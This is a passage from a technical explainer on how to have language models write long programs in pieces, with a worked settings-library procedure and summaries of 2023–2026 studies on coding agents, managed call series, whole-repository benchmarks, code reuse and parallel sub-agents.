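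Evidence from training on long texts is only a warning here, because training is a much stronger intervention than one long example in a prompt, and text is different from code. The bridge-building experiment is also a warning, because including a complete and excellent design in the prompt made the models' bridges fail more often. If a user tries a long worked example, the useful part is probably the code that connects the pieces: the loader, the shared helper and the error handling, with two or three converters to show how they plug in.

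## Building a long program in pieces

The code that connects the pieces is the best place to start, because every other piece has to fit it. Once it works, the user can ask for the converters in small groups and test each group before asking for the next. Coding agents already write programs this way, in many short answers, and the best can now rebuild complete small projects from a description. Their scores still fall steeply as projects get larger.

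### The procedure for the settings library

The user first fixes the interfaces, meaning the signature of each function and the rules that all the functions share. For the settings library, one short file can hold them (the three dots stand for code to write later):

```
# settings/text.py
def split_quantity(text: str) -> tuple[Decimal, str]: ...
# "1.5 CM" gives (Decimal("1.5"), "cm").
# Raises ValueError unless the text is a positive number and a unit.
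```

# settings/converters.py
def parse_length(text: str) -> int: ...      # micrometres
def parse_size(text: str) -> int: ...        # bytes; 1 KB is 1000 bytes
def parse_colour(text: str) -> tuple[int, int, int]: ...
# ... and 47 more

# settings/loader.py
def load_settings(path: str, converters: dict[str, Callable]) -> dict: ...
# If a converter raises ValueError, raises SettingsError with the line number.

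# Decisions
# A converter raises ValueError for bad input and no other error.
# If a file sets an option twice, the later value counts.
# Every quantity with a unit goes through split_quantity.
```

This step guards against functions that work alone but not together, such as a converter whose `KeyError` crashes the loader. The loader takes its converters as an argument, so the user can finish and test the loader before most of the converters exist.

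Next, the user writes the loader, `split_quantity`, and one converter, `parse_length`, all with tests and to the standard wanted for the rest of the library. The model can draft this code, but the user should read every line and try bad inputs, because a flaw here can spread to the other 49 converters. Every later request then includes `parse_length` and its tests as the worked example, which shows how a converter calls the helper and reports errors.

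The user then asks for the remaining converters about five at a time. An answer of 50 lines is far below any output limit and short enough that a stub or missing function is easy to spot. If each function has a 98 percent chance of being right, all five are right about nine times in ten. A function that needs careful thought, such as one that reads dates with time zones, should get its own request, since models reason less about each problem when a prompt contains several.

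Each group has to pass its tests before it joins the library. Besides the tests of single functions, at least one test should go through the loader. This one uses pytest, a common Python testing tool:

```
def test_loader_reports_bad_size(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "app.conf"
    path.write_text("cache = 2.5MB\nlimit = 10XB\n")
    converters = {"cache": parse_size, "limit": parse_size}
    with pytest.raises(SettingsError, match="line 2"):
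        load_settings(str(path), converters)
```

A `parse_size` that raises `KeyError` for the unknown unit "XB" fails here. The user should also rerun the tests of every earlier function, because a later one may force a change to shared code. Suppose the thirty-first converter reads temperatures. It must accept "-5 C", but `split_quantity` rejects negative numbers. A model that can't change the helper will probably write a second one inside the new function. It is better to change `split_quantity`, add the decision to the interface file, and rerun the old tests to check whether `parse_size` now accepts "-5MB".

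For the next group, the user starts a new conversation with the interface file, the worked example and the new specifications. The user leaves out the finished code because, as earlier sections explain, models copy flaws from nearby code, and loosely related code can lower their scores. Cost isn't a concern at this size, since the finished library is about 5,000 tokens by the last request, which cost four cents to include at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. For a program of 100,000 lines, cost and space matter too, since the code would fill a window of a million tokens.

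The experiments below test parts of this procedure, mostly on much larger programs.

### Two methods from 2023

GPT-4's context window held 8,192 tokens in 2023, so a program of several hundred lines strained it. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2023), in *L2MAC*, kept the program outside the window, in files, and gave the model one instruction at a time:

1. The model turns the user's request into an ordered list of instructions.
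2. Ordinary software starts an empty context with the first instruction and the names of the existing files.
3. The model asks to read the files it needs, then writes new files or rewrites old ones.
4. After each write, the software checks the syntax, runs unit tests that the model has written, and sends back any errors.
5. When the instruction is complete and the checks pass, the model summarises its work. The next context starts with that summary and the next instruction.

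The team asked for three web applications ten times each: a URL shortener, a social network and a chat service. L2MAC's programs averaged 330 to 395 lines, while GPT-4 alone wrote about 120. In a separate call, GPT-4 read the code and counted the requested features that worked. For the URL shortener, L2MAC's programs had 91.6 percent of the features, compared with 53.6 percent for GPT-4 alone. For the chat service, the figures were 59.4 and 11.0 percent. Having a model read the code is less reliable than running tests, but these gaps are large.

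GPT-4 alone stopped at 120 lines, or about 1,200 tokens, which is too few for the window to be the reason. It probably stopped before the program was finished, as the models in the previous section did, and the list of instructions probably kept it going. The detail in the instructions mattered too. AutoGPT, an agent that shortened the user's request to six sentences before starting, produced only 23 to 33 percent of the features. Holt and colleagues attribute this to the lost detail, which is a good reason to keep the full specification in a file.

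In *Function-constrained Program Synthesis*, Hajali and Budvytis (2023) studied what happens when a model has to build on functions supplied in the prompt. They wrote 21 replicas of common Python functions under new names, such as `get_length` for `len`, and told the model to call nothing else. GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 85.4 to 73.9 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 71.3 to 65.8 percent. They did not mark a program wrong for breaking the rule, so the drop came from worse code. GPT-4 called a forbidden function in 42.7 percent of its solutions.

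When the restricted model failed, a model wrote a new helper function for that problem, and the restricted model tried again with the helper in its prompt. With helpers written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 reached 73.1 percent, slightly more than it scored without the restriction. Some of this gain comes from the extra attempt alone.

The errors show what can go wrong with a private helper like `split_quantity`. Hajali and Budvytis list 17 problems that GPT-3.5 solved when it could write code freely but failed with the replicas, and all 17 failures were errors of logic. In one, the model forgot that `convert_to_binary` returns text beginning with "0b". Showing what each helper returns in the interface file, as the line for `split_quantity` does, guards against this. Current models are far better at calling functions they have just read about, so the 2023 figures for the losses no longer apply.

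### How coding agents write

A coding agent automates much of the L2MAC routine, calling the model again at each step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used two such agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The records cover about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 steps.

Coding agents write long programs in many short answers, so the output limit rarely constrains them. The median step produced 252 output tokens in Claude Code and 184 in Codex, counting reasoning. At ten tokens a line, 252 tokens is about 25 lines, and many steps contain only a command to run. The 99th-percentile Claude Code step produced 6,571 tokens, about 5 percent of today's usual output limit.

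Coding agents reread their earlier context at each step. The median Claude step reread about 126,000 tokens and wrote 252. Rereading made up 59.5 percent of the estimated cost of all the sessions, and output only 11.2 percent, although each reread token cost a tenth of the normal input price. Keeping an agent's context short therefore saves money. When the context nears the model's limit, the agent replaces most of it with a summary, which happened in 9.7 percent of sessions. A summary can leave out a decision made hours earlier, so decisions are safer recorded in a file.

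### One call against a managed series

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) compares a single call with a series of calls to the same model. In the series, a "manager" call writes a plan and chooses one task at a time, and a "worker" call carries it out. Every call starts with an empty context, but the calls share files that hold the plan, the notes and the current program. The software also runs the program on any public test cases it can and reports failures to the manager. The series lasts at most ten rounds.

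The tasks were 100 recent hard problems from LiveCodeBench, and each model attempted all of them five times. Models could write up to 128,000 tokens per call, including reasoning.

| Model | Pass@1, one call | Pass@1, managed series | Single calls that hit the cap | Calls in the series that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | 0 of 500 | 0 of 3,392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0 of 500 | 0 of 3,498 |
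| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | 150 of 500 | 108 of 3,235 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | 51 of 500 | 92 of 3,141 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | 11 of 500 | 49 of 3,525 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not run | 3 of 500 | not run |

All five models tested with both methods did better with the series of calls. The token cap explains little of this for most of them. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached it, and although Qwen3.8-27B hit it in 30 percent of its single calls, only 35 of those calls returned no code. The series solved 28 of those 35 cases, which accounts for 5.6 points of its 25.6-point lead. Raising the cap for single calls to 250,000 tokens added only 3.2 points, and in one of those longer calls the model repeated a single phrase 7,743 times.

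For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the series of workers hit the token cap more often in total than the single calls did, but the damage was smaller because a worker that runs out of tokens leaves the files as they were, and the next worker starts from them.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the work, because the series also had more attempts than the single call, cost roughly three times as much, and received test results for 73 of the 100 problems, while the single call received none. The measured gain also depended on the benchmark's scoring software. Before Gao and colleagues repaired faults in it, GPT-5.6 Terra's gain was 2.8 points instead of 7.2. In some of their other runs, the series did not help. Kimi K3 scored 86 percent with both methods when it could reason first, and Qwen3.6-35B did worse with the series when it could not reason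 first.

Contest problems have short solutions, so this is better evidence about solving hard problems than about writing long programs. Dividing the work should help more with a long program, because it may not fit in a single answer, but the experiment didn't include any long programs.

### Rebuilding whole projects

Several benchmarks from 2026 test much longer programs by removing the code of a real project and asking an agent to write it again. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, built 522 such tasks from popular Python packages. The model gets the package's public interface and has to write its modules, which in Python are usually single files. The project's original tests then give the score:

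score = (tests passed by the new package − tests passed by an empty one) / (tests passed by the original − tests passed by an empty one)

The score subtracts the tests that an empty package passes, so that doing nothing earns no credit. If the original package passes 200 tests, an empty package passes 20 and the new package passes 110, the score is (110 − 20)/(200 − 20), or 0.5. Thirteen models each had up to five attempts per module, with the results of running the code as feedback.

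| Average modules per package | Packages | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 117 | 0.393 | 0.525 | 0.543 |
| 19 | 111 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.394 |
| 32 | 116 | 0.146 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
| 71 | 96 | 0.086 | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| 119 | 82 | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.104 |

The average score falls by a factor of ten from the smallest packages to the largest. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the 13, scored zero on 41 percent of the tasks. Scores for other teams' agents declined just as steeply, so the cause is unlikely to be a weakness in the researchers' set-up.

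A second benchmark shows a gentler decline. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a system that turned real projects into 10,159 tasks, each with a written specification and tests. The median project has about 4,200 lines in 26 files. The paper measures a project's scope as log₁₀(lines) + log₁₀(1 + dependencies) − 2, where dependencies are other packages the project needs. A project with 4,200 lines and four dependencies scores about 2.3, and one ten times as long with the same dependencies scores 1 more. Qwen3.8-Max attempted each task five times. The share of attempts that earned full marks fell from 23.0 percent in the fifth of tasks with the smallest scope to 13.4 percent in the fifth with the largest.

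The two declines are hard to compare because only one of the scores gives partial credit. RepoFactory also began with projects under 40,000 lines, which limits the range of sizes.

Training can improve these results a great deal. After further training on successful RepoFactory attempts, a small Qwen model's score on a separate benchmark of whole projects rose from 23.8 to 46.4. In *DeNovoSWE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on tasks that call for writing a whole project from its documentation, which raised its score on a whole-project benchmark from 5.8 to 47.2 percent. Training on long texts had made LongWriter, from the previous section, worse at code, but training on projects that an agent built and tested step by step seems to work much better.

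The newest models do best on small projects. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a description of a product, an exact list of its functions and commands, and an empty folder. The agent has two hours, and a task counts as solved only if the code passes every hidden test. The 17 tasks come from open-source projects in six languages, including a URL parser in C++ and a tool for handling large files in Git.

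GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 15 of the 17 in just over four hours total, for about $81. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in an agent called OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code, so the software a model runs in can matter a good deal, though each figure comes from a single run per task. Both models completed the large-file tool, which has 498 tests.

Memory may help, because the first 11 projects are well known and their code is probably in the models' training data. But GPT-6 Astra also solved five of the other six, so memory is unlikely to explain its whole result.

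Across 18 combinations of model and agent, 172 of 306 runs failed. In 121 of these, the agent submitted a project that failed at least one test, and 95 of the 121 projects still passed at least 90 percent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra's two failed projects passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Such near misses usually lack a rule or mishandle an edge case, which a user with good tests can find and send back to the agent. The other 51 failed runs never got a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or ended without submitting anything. Splitting the work into pieces, and saving each one when it passes its tests, would at least leave a partial program from these runs.

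### Large changes to existing systems

Adding to a large program is harder than building a small one. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 changes to 29 large systems averaging 2.4 million lines of code, such as the Python language and the database DuckDB. Each task gives the agent the code from before the change and the project community's proposal for it, which is about 5,000 words long. The developers' own versions altered about 5,500 lines in 65 files on average. The agent's version must pass tests of the new behaviour without breaking the old.

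Claude Opus 5, in either of two agents, completed 14 percent of the tasks, the best result among 28 combinations of model and agent. The average was 3.4 percent. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 52.7 percent of the tests for new behaviour, so it often did part of the job. Agents most often failed because they missed some of the places that needed changes. Excluding one agent that often timed out, they altered only 37 to 65 percent of the existing files that the developers had altered.

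Peng and colleagues then gave three agents more help. They used the developers' solution to add a list of the files in the finished change and a specification of its functions to each proposal.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, proposal only | Tasks completed, with files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 34% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% |

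This is the best evidence for fixing the interfaces first, because the proposals stayed the same and only the design became explicit. Most users would probably see a smaller gain, since this design came from a solution known to work, and someone planning a new program will get some of the interfaces wrong. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol with the files and interfaces beat Claude Opus 5 without them, so an hour of human planning may help more than a better model.

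### Reusing existing code

Jin and colleagues also tried giving models existing code. They cut real projects into 1,424 components, each with its own interface, list of dependencies and tests. A typical component has 214 lines in two files. Their system, LEGO, searches this collection for components to use in each part of a new package. A model adapts each chosen component to the package and reruns the component's tests. The main model then joins the parts and fixes what fails.

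Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.4953 with LEGO and 0.3170 in Claude Code. The comparison slightly favours LEGO, because LEGO also used GPT-5.6 Terra to adapt the components and diagnose the failures. When the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B replaced GPT-5.6 Terra, the score was still 0.4661, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a second strong model.

This might look like a worked example at a larger scale, because the model again has finished code to draw on. To find out what made the difference, the researchers used the same components in several ways, with GPT-5.6 Terra in every role.

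| What happened to the retrieved code | Smallest packages | Largest packages | All packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved code | 0.569 | 0.135 | 0.3469 |
| The model could read it but not include it directly | 0.620 | 0.115 | 0.3544 |
| The package included it unchanged | 0.627 | 0.060 | 0.3430 |
| A general agent edited it into the package | 0.637 | 0.136 | 0.4093 |
| LEGO adapted and tested each component | 0.686 | 0.338 | 0.5134 |

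The method in the second row is the closest to a worked example, and it added only 0.0075 overall. It seems to have helped with the smallest packages and hurt with the largest. The gain from LEGO came from putting adapted, tested code into the program, which is ordinary software reuse. The settings library is about the size of the smallest packages, so showing the model a finished module may help a little. But if a tested size parser already exists, adapting it is better than showing it to the model and asking for a new one.

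Some of LEGO's advantage came from reusing components of the same project the model was rebuilding. When Jin and colleagues excluded these components, GPT-5.6 Terra's score fell from 0.5134 to 0.4743, and its score on the largest packages fell from 0.338 to 0.221. Both scores were still well above those without reuse, but the gain will probably be smaller for a program with no closely related existing code.

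### Several agents at once

Once the interfaces are fixed, several agents could write different converters at the same time. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 354 tasks. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each did every task twice, once with permission to start extra agents, called sub-agents, and once without.

Sub-agents helped mainly on the longest tasks. LoopsBench is a benchmark of 28 long development tasks with dependent stages. With sub-agents, Claude Code completed six of them instead of two and Codex completed seven instead of six, while Kimi Code completed seven either way. On 100 short bug repairs, adding sub-agents reduced Claude Code's successes from 83 to 59 and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59. Runs with sub-agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens and took longer on average despite the parallel work.

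Li and colleagues read every run that used sub-agents and found 804 coordination failures. In 213, agents overwrote each other's work or wrote in the same place. In 154, starting too many sub-agents used up the budget. Only five happened because agents had not agreed on interfaces, perhaps because the main agent usually wrote the shared code first.

One of their cases closely resembles the settings library. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line tool for biological data. It wrote the shared code, then gave 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. Only two reported back in time. The main agent never combined or tested the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. For the 50 converters, it would be safer to use a few agents, give each its own file, and set a deadline that leaves time to run the loader's tests on the combined library.
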